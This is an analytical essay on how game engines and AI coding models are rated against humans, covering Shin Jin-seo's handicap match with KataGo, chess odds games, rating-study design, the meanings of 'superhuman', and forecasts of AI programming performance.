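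Test designers also look for questions that are harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. The ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo misjudged in Go are an extreme case. Suppose a program solves 80 percent of ordinary Go problems and average professionals solve half, which gives the program a lead of 241 rating points. If a fifth of the test is replaced with ring problems, which the program always gets wrong and the professionals still solve half the time, the program's score falls to 64 percent and its lead to 100 points. Both leads are correct for the problems used, so the size of the lead depends on who chose them.

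There are four main kinds of link between machine and human ratings:

| Link | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct games on equal terms | Both sides win or draw often enough | The people who played are typical of the human pool |
| Handicap games | A handicap that makes the games close | The handicap's value in rating points is known |
| Third players | Many games against both sides | The third player is equally strong against both |
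| Shared tasks | Problems that neither side always solves or always fails | The problems are equally hard for people and machines of equal skill |

Programming contests link models to people through shared tasks. For board games, most of the evidence comes from the other three.

### Direct games

A match on equal terms needs no conversion, since the score gives the machine's lead in human rating points. In Go, such matches were informative only for a short time. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the great players of his generation, 4–1 in 2016. That score means a lead of 241 points, but with only five games the 95 percent range is about −160 to +920. The following year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0. Aju News reported that in January 2019 HanDol, a program by a Korean game publisher, beat 18-year-old Shin Jin-seo, the fifth professional to lose to it.

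AlphaGo Zero, a later version, won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee. This connects Lee to AlphaGo Zero through a shared opponent, but the link between Lee and that opponent is still based on five games.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin is now the world's top-ranked player. In July 2026 he played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. According to *2점 깔고 도전합니다* (이, 2026), Shin considered it impossible to beat today's programs on equal terms. He expected to be the favorite with three stones and thought two would give him a reasonable chance of winning. The organizers had all three games played regardless of the score.

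In a two-stone game, Black has two stones on the board before White's first move. White normally gets about 7.5 points, called komi, as compensation for moving second. In this match KataGo played White and got only half a point. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed in *go lives*, put Shin's head start at about 18 points.

The time limits also favored Shin. He had five hours plus one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The second game lasted 290 moves, so KataGo had at most about 48 minutes in total.

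Shin lost the first game, resigning after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). Morse says an odd early move by KataGo unsettled Shin, who played too defensively and then too aggressively.

For the second game, Shin chose the "flying dagger", a long corner sequence he had studied thoroughly. It fills a large part of the board and leaves less room for complications. KataGo fought back in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that he had at one point expected to lose. He won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours, according to 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

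In the third game, Shin avoided fighting and won by 11.5 points. 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) cites a Korean news agency's report that few insiders had expected a human victory and many would have counted a single win as a success.

What do three games show? Two wins and one loss mean odds of 2 to 1, so the best estimate is that Shin, with two stones and these time limits, was 120 rating points ahead of KataGo. For a 95 percent range, let p be Shin's chance of winning each game. The lower end is the p at which he would win at least two of three games only 2.5 percent of the time:

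3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.025, so p = 0.094

The upper end is the p at which he would fail to win all three only 2.5 percent of the time:

1 − p³ = 0.025, so p = 0.992

In rating points, the range runs from about −390 to +830, so the match is compatible both with KataGo being a 10-to-1 favorite even after giving two stones and with Shin being a favorite by more than 100 to 1. Narrowing the range to 100 points either way would take about 46 games between evenly matched players, or three months at the match's pace of one game every two days.

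Other games make Shin's result against KataGo more surprising. FineArt, another strong program, gives professionals two stones on a Go server, and Morse says it wins about 90 percent of these games. If Shin's chance had been only 10 percent per game, he would have won at least two of three games about once in 36 matches.

But the conditions were different. The server games are casual and allow one minute per move. KataGo also has a mode for handicap games, in which it plays as if it could search further than its opponent and so takes more risks to complicate the game. Morse believes the organizers had turned down some of these features. Shin is also much stronger than the average professional. The match result isn't enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

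### From stones to rating points

To estimate KataGo's lead over Shin in an even game, one has to know what two stones are worth in rating points:

KataGo's lead in an even game = value of the handicap − Shin's advantage with it

The value of a handicap depends on how well the players play. Beginners often make mistakes that cost 30 points, so a head start of 18 points can disappear in one move. Strong players seldom lose so much at once. Suppose two equal players' final margins vary from game to game along a normal curve. An 18-point head start then has the following effects:

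| Standard deviation of the margin | Chance of winning with 18 extra points | Value in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 67 percent | 126 |
| 20 points | 82 percent | 259 |
| 10 points | 96 percent | 571 |

If Shin's advantage with two stones was really 120 points, KataGo's lead in an even game would be 6, 139 or 451 points, depending on the row. His advantage may have been larger still. 凤凰网 put Shin's chance of winning at the start of the third game at 99 percent. This is presumably a Go program's estimate, which describes play between two copies of that program. By that measure, his advantage was about 800 points, and KataGo's lead would be nearly 680.

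Varying the handicap would help settle this, whereas more games with two stones would only make the estimate of Shin's advantage at that handicap more precise. If Shin scored two thirds with an 18-point head start and one third with a 10-point head start, then 8 points on the board would be worth 241 rating points for this pair. Changing komi would allow such small steps, whereas one stone is worth about 14 points by Morse's estimate. The organizers would still have to extrapolate to an even game, but over a shorter distance.

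The final margins give more information than wins and losses. Shin started about 18.5 points ahead and lost about 14 of those points in the second game and 7 in the third. Morse noted that an opponent who loses only 7 points might stay close in an even game without komi, but didn't believe Shin could do this against KataGo. A player who is ahead can deliberately give up points to simplify the position, as Shin did in the third game. In an even game he would have no lead to give up and would have to fight more.

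Some headlines left out the handicap. The headlines of 천 and 凤凰网 mention the two stones, but 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다*, mentions neither the stones nor the time limits in the headline or summary. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* also leaves the stones and time limits out of its headline, and calls the contest a "3-hour match", although the second game alone took nearly five hours. A reader who applied the Elo formula to the 2–1 score would place the best human 120 points above KataGo, although Shin had ruled out winning an even game.

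### Piece odds in chess

Chess players give a handicap, called odds, by starting without a pawn or a piece, or by letting the opponent make extra moves. Kaufman's engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura in 2016, each with a different handicap, such as a missing pawn. Komodo drew the first three and won the last. In 2020 it played the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon at knight odds and lost 5–1.

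Smerdon's score with the extra knight corresponds to a 280-point rating advantage. A knight isn't worth a fixed number of rating points, so we can't subtract 280 from its value to get Komodo's lead in an even game. The knight's value depends on how the engine plays without it. An ordinary engine picks moves as if its opponent will find the best replies, so when it is a knight down, it may play a line that loses slowly instead of one that would confuse a person.

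Developers of the neural-network engine Lc0 (also called Leela) have trained networks for odds games. Bots using these networks, such as LeelaKnightOdds on Lichess, seek complications and avoid exchanging pieces. They have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without one knight. Compared with Komodo's loss to Smerdon, these wins suggest that training for odds games can make up for much of the missing piece, though the faster time limits also help the machine.

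A network trained for odds games isn't necessarily stronger in ordinary chess, because its results measure how well it plays when giving odds. Similarly, KataGo's handicap mode would have changed the match with Shin without making KataGo better in even games. To convert odds results into an ordinary rating, a tester should use the same version and settings in both kinds of game. The tester would also need opponents who can score points in both, which rules out the strongest engines at full strength.

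### A Go program on the professional scale

Tseng and colleagues wanted to show that even a superhuman vision-transformer program could lose to an adversary, so they needed to know how strong their program was. They checked its strength in three ways, which they describe on the project page *Vision transformer*.

The program played KataGo, and the team used the results to estimate its rating at 3877 on the Goratings scale when it used 32,768 visits per move. This is about the level of the strongest professionals, and the team called it "just shy of superhuman". KataGo is the link between the program and human players, so the estimate depends on where KataGo belongs on a scale made from professionals' games. The estimate also assumes that a program that does well against KataGo does equally well against people, although the program and KataGo both learned by playing against themselves.

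The team then put the program on the public Go server KGS under the name ViTKata001. It ranked among the top players there and beat several bots based on KataGo. This is evidence that it was very strong, but KGS has its own ranking system, so a high rank there doesn't show that the program would be rated 3877 on Goratings.

Finally, the team paid two professionals to play against the program. It beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, and lost its first game to Ryan Li, a 4-dan. Li opened with the flying dagger, the same kind of sequence Shin later used against KataGo. KataGo had trained on specially constructed positions from this opening, but the new program had not. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in a second game, and the program won by 4 points.

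Two wins in three games give the same range as Shin's match, from 390 points below the opponents to 830 above. Because of the agreement with Li, the restricted game also measured the program's strength when opponents avoid a known weakness, rather than its overall strength. Without that game, the score was 1–1. If the program had been 600 points stronger than both opponents, it would have had only about a 6 percent chance of losing at least one of these two games.

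The program used 65,536 visits in the professional games, twice as many as at the setting rated 3877. Those games therefore don't test that rating directly, and the program would probably have done slightly worse at the lower setting. Together, the three checks make it plausible that the program played at a strong professional level, which was enough for the team's purpose, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a rating of 3877 from one of 3700.

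### Human-like programs and server bots

A third player could connect the human and machine pools if it were a program that can play thousands of games. The Maia chess programs look well suited to this, because they imitate human play and have Lichess ratings. After an engine plays many games against Maia, the tester can calculate the rating difference from the results and add it to Maia's Lichess rating to estimate the engine's rating on the human scale.

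The result is accurate only if people and Maia with the same rating would do equally well against that engine. Suppose an engine scores 91 percent against maia-1900, which has a Lichess rating of 1816. This would put the engine at about 2216 on the Lichess scale. But if it would score only 85 percent against people rated 1816, because they notice and target a weakness in its play, its correct rating is about 2117, roughly 100 points lower.

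Maia imitates typical human moves, but it doesn't study an opponent between games or prepare an opening, as Shin did. It also doesn't get nervous, which may matter just as much. 羊城晚报's report on the match notes that when a strong program starts a fight, its human opponent tends to assume it has already worked everything out, which affects the human's mood and choice of strategy. Kaufman's slowed-down version of Lc0 has the same limitation as a substitute for people.

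Bots on public servers play real people, but only those who choose to play them. A professional who challenges FineArt for fun may try a risky idea they would avoid with prize money at stake. Others may stop playing after two losses, which leaves the bot with more games against stubborn or confident opponents. Some may secretly use an engine. The server's operator could reduce these problems by assigning opponents at random and counting abandoned games, but this would require including the bot in the normal pairing system.

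With several bots, researchers can see how far the assumption fails, which they can't do with a single case such as DeepMind's chess network. Variation between bots also limits the precision of the link. If the offset differs from bot to bot with a standard deviation of 150 points, the average over five bots has a standard error of 67 points, even if each has played a million games. Five versions of the same engine would not count as five bots, since they would probably share the same peculiarities.

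### A design for a linking study

To put engines on a human scale, a study should start with machines that people can still beat. It could limit how many positions one engine examines per move, using four levels with engine-list ratings of 2000, 2300, 2600 and 2900. Limiting search is better than inserting deliberate blunders, because people may find those unusually easy to punish. The human opponents at each level should be people who score between about 25 and 75 percent against the engine. At either end of that range, a game is still three quarters as informative as one between equals.

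Spreading the games over many people matters more than it may seem. Suppose that people with the same rating differ in how well they do against machines, with a standard deviation of 100 points. If n people each play k close games at one level, the standard error of that level's human rating is

sqrt(100²/n + 4 × 173.7²/(n × k))

The first term comes from the differences between people and the second from luck in the games. With 400 games per level, the organizers could invite 4 people for 100 games each or 40 people for 10 games each. Fitting a straight line through the four levels, as in the earlier conversion, then gives these standard errors:

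| People per level | Games per person | Error at each level | Error in human points per engine point | Error for an engine rated 3600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 53 | 0.08 | 95 |
| 40 | 10 | 23 | 0.035 | 42 |

Both plans need 1,600 games, but the second cuts the error by more than half. The people should also differ in age, style and experience with engines. If the conversion differs between people who train with engines every day and people who never do, the study should report both conversions, because a single number for "human strength" would leave out an important difference.

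The last column of the table assumes that the line stays straight above 2900, where the engine would have few opponents left. Handicaps can extend the data. At levels where people can score both with and without an extra pawn, the organizers can measure how many rating points the pawn is worth and whether that value rises or falls as the engine gets stronger. They can then give people the extra pawn against stronger settings, measure a larger handicap at levels where the pawn still keeps games close, and continue upward. Errors add up with every step, so the strongest engines would get wide rating ranges.

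Organizers can adjust the handicap as results come in. A player who loses two games in a row gets a larger head start in the next game, and after two wins in a row, a smaller one. This keeps the scores near 50 percent without anyone guessing the right handicap beforehand. Organizers must fix the rule in advance, or they could stop at a handicap that happens to suit their expectations.

Every result needs a record of the program version, the number of positions or visits per move, the hardware, both sides' time, and whether the machine may calculate during the opponent's turn. For the July match, DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分* gives the hardware as four RTX 3090 graphics cards, but the site labels the item as AI-generated. A program can calculate more in twenty seconds on four such cards than on a laptop. A fixed number of visits is easier to reproduce than a time limit, although people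 experience the match in terms of time.

Match conditions should also change one at a time. Morse reports that the sponsors want to hold a match against KataGo every year. For the next one, they may let the program think during its opponent's turn and switch on its handicap mode, while keeping the two stones. If Shin then lost 3–0, nobody could tell which of the two changes had mattered, or whether either had. A yearly series with the same settings and more games would be less exciting to watch, but it would give a better estimate of the gap.

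Finally, the organizers should set some matches aside and predict their results before looking at them. If the conversion predicts that a group of people will score 50 percent against a certain engine, a score outside 40 to 60 percent over 100 games with no draws would be evidence against the conversion. A test of that size can detect an error of more than about 70 rating points, and one with 400 games can detect an error of more than about 35.

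The test should preferably use a different type of engine from those used to fit the conversion. A conversion fitted only to games against Stockfish, at various settings, might predict further Stockfish games very well and still be wrong about Lc0. The human players should also be new, because those from the first round have had time to learn how the machine plays.

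## What "expert level" and "superhuman" claim, and what they do to forecasts

Even when a rating is carefully measured, the public usually hears only a word such as "expert" or "superhuman". People use each word for several different claims, and one claim can become true of a program years before another.

### Three meanings of "expert level"

"Expert" can be a title. Codeforces gives it to users rated from 1600 to 1899, and the US Chess Federation to players rated from 2000 to 2199. OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an estimated Codeforces rating of 1673 for the company's model o1, which is in the site's expert range.

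Organizations set their thresholds differently. In 1981 the chess program Cray Blitz reached 2258 in American tournaments and became the first computer with a master's rating, which starts at 2200 in the United States. American ratings are generally thought to run about 100 points above FIDE's, so Cray Blitz would have had roughly 2160 internationally, well short of the 2300 required for the FIDE Master title.

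A percentile depends on who else is in the pool. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimated that DeepMind's program AlphaCode had a Codeforces rating of 1238, which placed it in the top 28 percent of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. OpenAI later put o1-preview's rating of 1258 at the 62nd percentile. Although o1-preview's rating was 20 points higher, its percentile was about ten points lower. Either the active users had changed or the two companies counted them differently.

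A program's percentile can change even when its play stays the same. Suppose a program is rated above 720 of a site's 1,000 active users. If 500 beginners join and all rank below it, the program rises from the 72nd percentile to the 81st. If the 500 weakest of the original users leave instead, it falls to the 44th.

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, compared o1-preview with a much larger pool, all the world's programmers. In March 2025 he called the model roughly the millionth-best competitive programmer and divided that rank by the world's 30 to 40 million programmers, which put it in the top 2 to 3 percent (Business Today, 2025). Among active Codeforces users, it was only in the top 38 percent. Most programmers in the larger pool presumably never enter contests, so nobody knows how they would do.

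"Expert level" can also mean that a program's results match those of particular experts, so whether the claim holds depends on which experts are chosen. At the 1995 Aegon tournament in The Hague, 48 computers scored about 54 percent against 48 people. At that year's Harvard Cup, six programs scored 35 percent against six grandmasters. At the 1997 Aegon tournament, the computers were narrowly ahead overall, but Yona Kosashvili beat all six programs he faced.

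Results like these need no conversion between rating scales. They show how the programs did against the people who took part, and they require an assumption about opponents only when extended to other experts. A title or percentile derived from a machine-only rating depends on the zero point, the spread and the assumption that the program is equally strong against everybody.

### Four meanings of "superhuman"

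"Superhuman" has a similar range of meanings, with different requirements:

| Claim | Zero point and spread | Equal strength against all opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Its rating on an engine list is higher than the best human's | Both needed | Needed |
| It beat the best human in a match | Neither needed | Needed to extend the result to other people |
| It outscored everyone on the same tasks | Neither needed | Replaced by an assumption about how typical the tasks are |
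| No human can beat it, even after preparing | Neither needed | Cannot be assumed, because this is what the claim is about |

The claim about ratings needs the most assumptions, although it is the easiest to make, since anyone can compare two published numbers. The claim about prepared opponents needs no rating scale but is the hardest to establish. It concerns how a program does against its most difficult opponent, whereas a rating averages over the opponents it has played.

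IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. That result satisfies the claim about a match, but it is a weak measurement of the difference in strength, because the score corresponds to a lead of 58 rating points with a standard error of about 100. If two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39 percent chance of winning a six-game match. An earlier version of Deep Blue lost 4–2 to Kasparov in 1996.

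The 1997 match is also weak evidence about how prepared opponents would do. Kasparov complained that IBM had withheld Deep Blue's recent games, and IBM refused a rematch and dismantled the machine. Vladimir Kramnik had much better conditions for his 2002 match against the program Fritz. He had several months to practice against a copy, and the program's code was frozen before the match. He won two games by steering toward positions that computers of the time handled badly, and the match ended 4–4. In 2006 he again received a copy in advance, this time of Deep Fritz, but lost the match without winning a game.

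In 2006 the chess engine Rybka had a rating of 2902 on the SSDF list, above the 2851 that Kasparov had reached in 1999, but unlike Deep Blue it had not played a match against the world champion. It played few games against grandmasters without giving a handicap. In 2008 it scored 1½ out of 2 in such games against Vadim Milov, then 28th in the world. Milov won two other short matches in which Rybka gave a handicap.

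Results from other programs are better evidence that engines of Rybka's generation were superhuman. Hydra beat the world's seventh-ranked player, Michael Adams, 5½–½ in 2005. Ruslan Ponomariov's win against Fritz that November was the last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions. Together with Kramnik's defeat, these results make 2005 or 2006 a sensible date for when engines became superhuman, even if SSDF's ratings were somewhat wrong.

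KataGo is superhuman by rating. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated that it passed the top-ranked Go professional while examining only about 128 positions per move. It has not won a match against the best human on even terms, but Shin Jin-seo has said he could not win such a game, so there is little doubt that KataGo would win. The versions Wang's team tested are not superhuman against prepared opponents, because people could beat them after studying the games of a program trained to defeat KataGo.

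### Does a program that people can learn to beat deserve the word?

After Kellin Pelrine's wins with the adversary's method, Go players and AI researchers argued online about whether any superhuman Go program existed.

Those who thought Pelrine deserved credit for the win compared him to someone who beats Magnus Carlsen with a surprise prepared with a chess engine or found in an old book, and who still gets credit for winning. The adversary also couldn't supply Pelrine's moves during the game, so he had to understand the idea and carry it out in new positions, as he would with advice from a human coach.

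Others answered that people were only carrying out a strategy that a program had found. If someone played millions of practice games against a perfect simulation of Carlsen and then won with a strategy found that way, it would be unclear who had beaten Carlsen. The weakness is also very narrow. David Wu, KataGo's creator, guessed that such large rings of stones arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand.

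The comparison with Carlsen seems fair about credit, but the cases differ in two ways. Carlsen would drop a refuted opening before the next game, while an unchanged version of KataGo keeps making the same mistake. A surprise would probably give Carlsen's opponent a small advantage that only another very strong player could turn into a win, whereas Pelrine, an amateur, could beat a top program almost every time.

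Much of the disagreement disappears once people say which opponents they mean. KataGo is superhuman against opponents who play ordinary Go, including all professionals who haven't studied its weakness. That is what matters for predicting a tournament or choosing a program to analyze games. But when someone relies on a system that others have a motive to defeat, what matters is how it performs against opponents who have studied its weaknesses, and it would be a mistake to call KataGo superhuman there without qualification.

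### Forty-nine years from beginner to superhuman

The definitions of "expert level" and "superhuman" also affect estimates of how fast AI improves. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), written mainly by Katja Grace, estimates that computers took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. People can use such figures as precedents when they forecast how long AI will take to pass through the human range in other fields.

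The 49 years run from 1957 to 2006, when Rybka's rating of 2902 exceeded Kasparov's 2851. AI Impacts rejected Deep Blue's victory as the end date because winning a match doesn't imply having the higher rating. It calls 2851 the highest human rating at the time. That was the highest rating anyone had reached, but Kasparov had retired in 2005, and the top active player in July 2006, Veselin Topalov, was rated 2813.

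That is reasonable given six games. But a reader who takes "superhuman" to mean beating the champion in a match would end the period in 1997 and get 40 years. A reader who also counts fast games could end it in 1994, when the program Chess Genius eliminated Kasparov from a rapid tournament.

How much does the 2006 date depend on SSDF's calibration? AI Impacts gives 3558 as the highest rating on the list in July 2020, so the top of the list rose by

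(3558 − 2902) / (2020 − 2006) = 656/14 ≈ 47 points a year

An error of 100 points in the list's level therefore moves the crossing by 100/47, or about two years. An error of this size is realistic, since SSDF lowered its whole list by 100 points in 2000. Changing the definition of "superhuman" from a higher rating to a match win moves the date by nine years, more than four times as much.

An error in spread has a different effect. Suppose SSDF and human ratings agree at 2500, and each SSDF point above that is worth only 0.6 human points. Rybka's 2902 then becomes 2741 on the human scale, and an engine needs an SSDF rating of 3085 to match Kasparov's 2851. The following table uses the steady rise of 47 points a year to estimate when the best engine passed 2851 under different assumptions:

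| Assumption about the SSDF list | Crossing | Years from 1957 | Years from crossing to 2020 | Lead over 2851 in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points too low | 2003 | 46 | 17 | 807 |
| Correct | 2005 | 48 | 15 | 707 |
| 100 points too high | 2007 | 50 | 13 | 607 |
| One point worth 0.75 human points | 2007 | 50 | 13 | 443 |
| One point worth 0.6 human points | 2010 | 53 | 10 | 284 |
| One point worth 0.5 human points | 2012 | 55 | 8 | 178 |

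(With a correct list, the trend line crosses in 2005 because Rybka was already 51 points above Kasparov's peak in 2006.)

The time from beginner to superhuman is between 46 and 55 years in every row of the table. The length of the superhuman period up to 2020 varies by a factor of two, and the engines' lead in 2020 varies by a factor of more than four. So the table supports the claim that chess programs took about half a century to pass through the human range, but it can't be used to measure precisely how far they went in the next decade and a half. AI Impacts gives about 11 years of superhuman progress in its summary and at least 14 in its text. The superhuman period also hasn't ended, since new engine versions still beat old ones.

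The last row implies that no program reached Kasparov's peak before 2012, which is unlikely given results against people. Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz in 2006, and in 2009 a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, for a performance rating of 2898. Ten games are weak evidence, but programs could also run on computers far more powerful than that phone.

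The starting date is less certain than the date of the crossing. AI Impacts took it from a graph in *Robot*, a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which shows a machine rated about 800 in 1957. Grace could not find Moravec's source. Another graph, also without sources, shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, which would make the period 56 years. AI Impacts preferred Moravec's date partly because it wanted to err toward a shorter period.

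Ratings from games against people give a rough check on Moravec's date. The program Mac Hack VI had a US rating of 1529 at the end of 1968, and Cray Blitz reached 2258 in 1981, a rise of about 58 points a year. Extending that line backward gives a rating of 800 in about 1956. Two programs are weak evidence for a trend, especially one extended back to when hardly any chess programs existed, but they make Moravec's date believable.

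### OpenAI's forecasts of first place in programming

When OpenAI announced o3's Codeforces rating of 2727 in December 2024, the site's users had no way to check it. In *Petition*, di_z (2024) asked which problems the model had solved and proposed letting OpenAI's models enter live Codeforces contests.

OpenAI's February 2025 paper, which gives o3 a rating of 2724, answered some of these questions. The team tested o3 on 12 contests held after its training data ended. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 programs, a learned scoring function ranked them, and the system could submit up to ten. It solved 73 of the 102 problems, or 72 percent. The best human contestants solved more than 85 percent, and the paper describes them as "much stronger" than o3.

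The paper also shows that raoxj's assumption about speed did not apply to o3, because OpenAI gave the model no credit for answering within a minute. For each solved problem, o3 got the median score of the people who solved it after the same number of failed attempts. OpenAI says that using the real times would have raised o3's rating.

By then the company's leaders were talking about ranks instead of ratings. *Dialogue at UTokyo GlobE #14* (University of Tokyo, 2025) describes a February 3 event in Tokyo where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Weil spoke to students. Altman said that the company's first reasoning model had ranked around millionth among competitive programmers, a later one in the top 10,000, and o3 175th. He said an internal model was at about 50th, and he thought OpenAI might reach first place by the end of the year.

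In March, Weil also gave o3's rank as 175th but put o1 at roughly 1,000th, according to Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil* (2025). He expected AI to become better than people at competitive coding "forever" in 2025. In July, a company spokesperson said that models like o3 ranked in the top 100 in coding and math contests, PC Gamer reported.

These ranks don't all fit OpenAI's percentiles. If 175th place is the 99.8th percentile, the pool has about 90,000 people. The paper puts o1 at the 89th percentile, which is about 10,000th place in that pool. That agrees with Altman and is ten times lower than Weil's figure. The paper puts o1-preview at the 62nd percentile, or about 34,000th place. A pool of 90,000 has no millionth place, so that rank must come from another population or a rough guess.

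Ranks also made first place look closer than it was. The highest human rating at the end of 2024 was 3985, which was 1,258 points above o3's announced rating. By the Elo formula, o3 would have finished ahead of that person in about one contest in 1,400. Altman's forecast still had some basis, because the ratings of OpenAI's models had risen from 808 for GPT-4o to 2727 for o3 during 2024.

Many forecasters agreed with Altman. At one point in 2025, traders on the play-money prediction site Manifold gave a 69 percent chance that the best AI score on Codeforces at the end of the year would be 4000 or more (*Top score on codeforces by an AI model*).

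Whether AI reached first place in 2025 depends on the contest. In July an OpenAI model came second in AtCoder's heuristic final, and Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's models weren't good enough to compete in the algorithm division that year. In September OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals, one more than the best student team. Around the same time, The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, judged that at least a few dozen people were still ahead of the top models on Codeforces.

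OpenAI's system won both AtCoder finals in July 2026. According to The Decoder, Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said at the time that the company could not have solved most of the algorithm problems six months earlier. That implies it would have solved at most two of the five and, unless those were the two hardest, scored less than the best human's 4,300 points.

Altman's forecast was therefore right by September 2025 if first place means beating every student team at the ICPC. Measured against the world's best individual programmers, it was probably several months too early, which is a small error given how large the gap still was in February 2025.

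### Wording a forecast question

A forecast question is useful only if people who disagree about the future will later agree on what happened. Several questions about AI and programming have not met this standard.

*When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics* (qumeric, 2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolved to February 3, 2025. That month, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 395.64 points on the 2024 IOI problems, above the gold threshold of about 360, but o3 was tested after the contest had ended. The system that OpenAI entered live in 2024 scored 213 points under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem and 362.14 with 10,000. An OpenAI system first reached a gold-level score in a live contest in August 2025, so a question that required a live contest would have resolved six months later.

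The score needed for a medal also changes from year to year. At the IOI, gold took about 360 points in 2024, 438 in 2025 and 361 in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls medals "a fickle metric" because the score needed for gold depends only on how people do. If the problems are hard for people but happen to suit AI systems, gold becomes easier for a system that hasn't improved.

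When a forecasting question sets a fixed rating as its target, the answer can depend on the formula used to calculate the rating. One Manifold question defined superhuman performance as a Codeforces rating above 3985, announced and verified by an AI company before the end of 2025. Suppose a model comes first in every simulated contest against 1,000 people rated 2200. The formula that leaves out the added 1 gives the model a rating of 3400, so the question resolves "no". OpenAI's method uses the rating that makes the observed places most probable. That rating has no upper limit for a model that always wins, so the question resolves "yes". To avoid this, the question would have to specify the formula and the contests, or ask about places instead of ratings.

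Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?* avoids some of these problems. It requires a fully automated agent that submits solutions to Codeforces, limits the agent to $80 of computing per contest, and resolves to the percentage of people with lower ratings. But its creator later decided it would resolve to 0 percent if nobody could find a qualifying agent on the site. Forecasters then have to predict whether anyone will enter an agent, and a zero given for that reason doesn't measure what AI can do. Canceling the question in that case would be better.

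Questions about winning a particular event are easier to settle. RyanBeck (2024), in *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?*, asked about live results within a fixed year. Forecasters gave it a 1 percent chance, and it resolved "no". Such questions should still specify the allowed hardware, attempts and human help, and how they resolve if no AI system enters.

A forecasting question about prepared opponents has to give people a fair chance to prepare. A question about Go might read: "By the end of 2027, will any of ten players named in advance win at least four of ten even games against a version of KataGo that they have had for three months?" It would fix the number of visits per move, forbid computer help during play, require published game records, and be void if fewer than five of the players took part.

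Limiting the test to a list of named players makes it less likely that someone passes by luck. A player with a 5 percent chance of winning each game has about a 0.1 percent chance of winning four or more out of ten, so ten such players would produce a false "yes" about 1 percent of the time. If anyone could try and 1,000 such players did, that chance would rise to 64 percent. A player who had found a real weakness and had a 50 percent chance of winning each game would pass the test 83 percent of the time.
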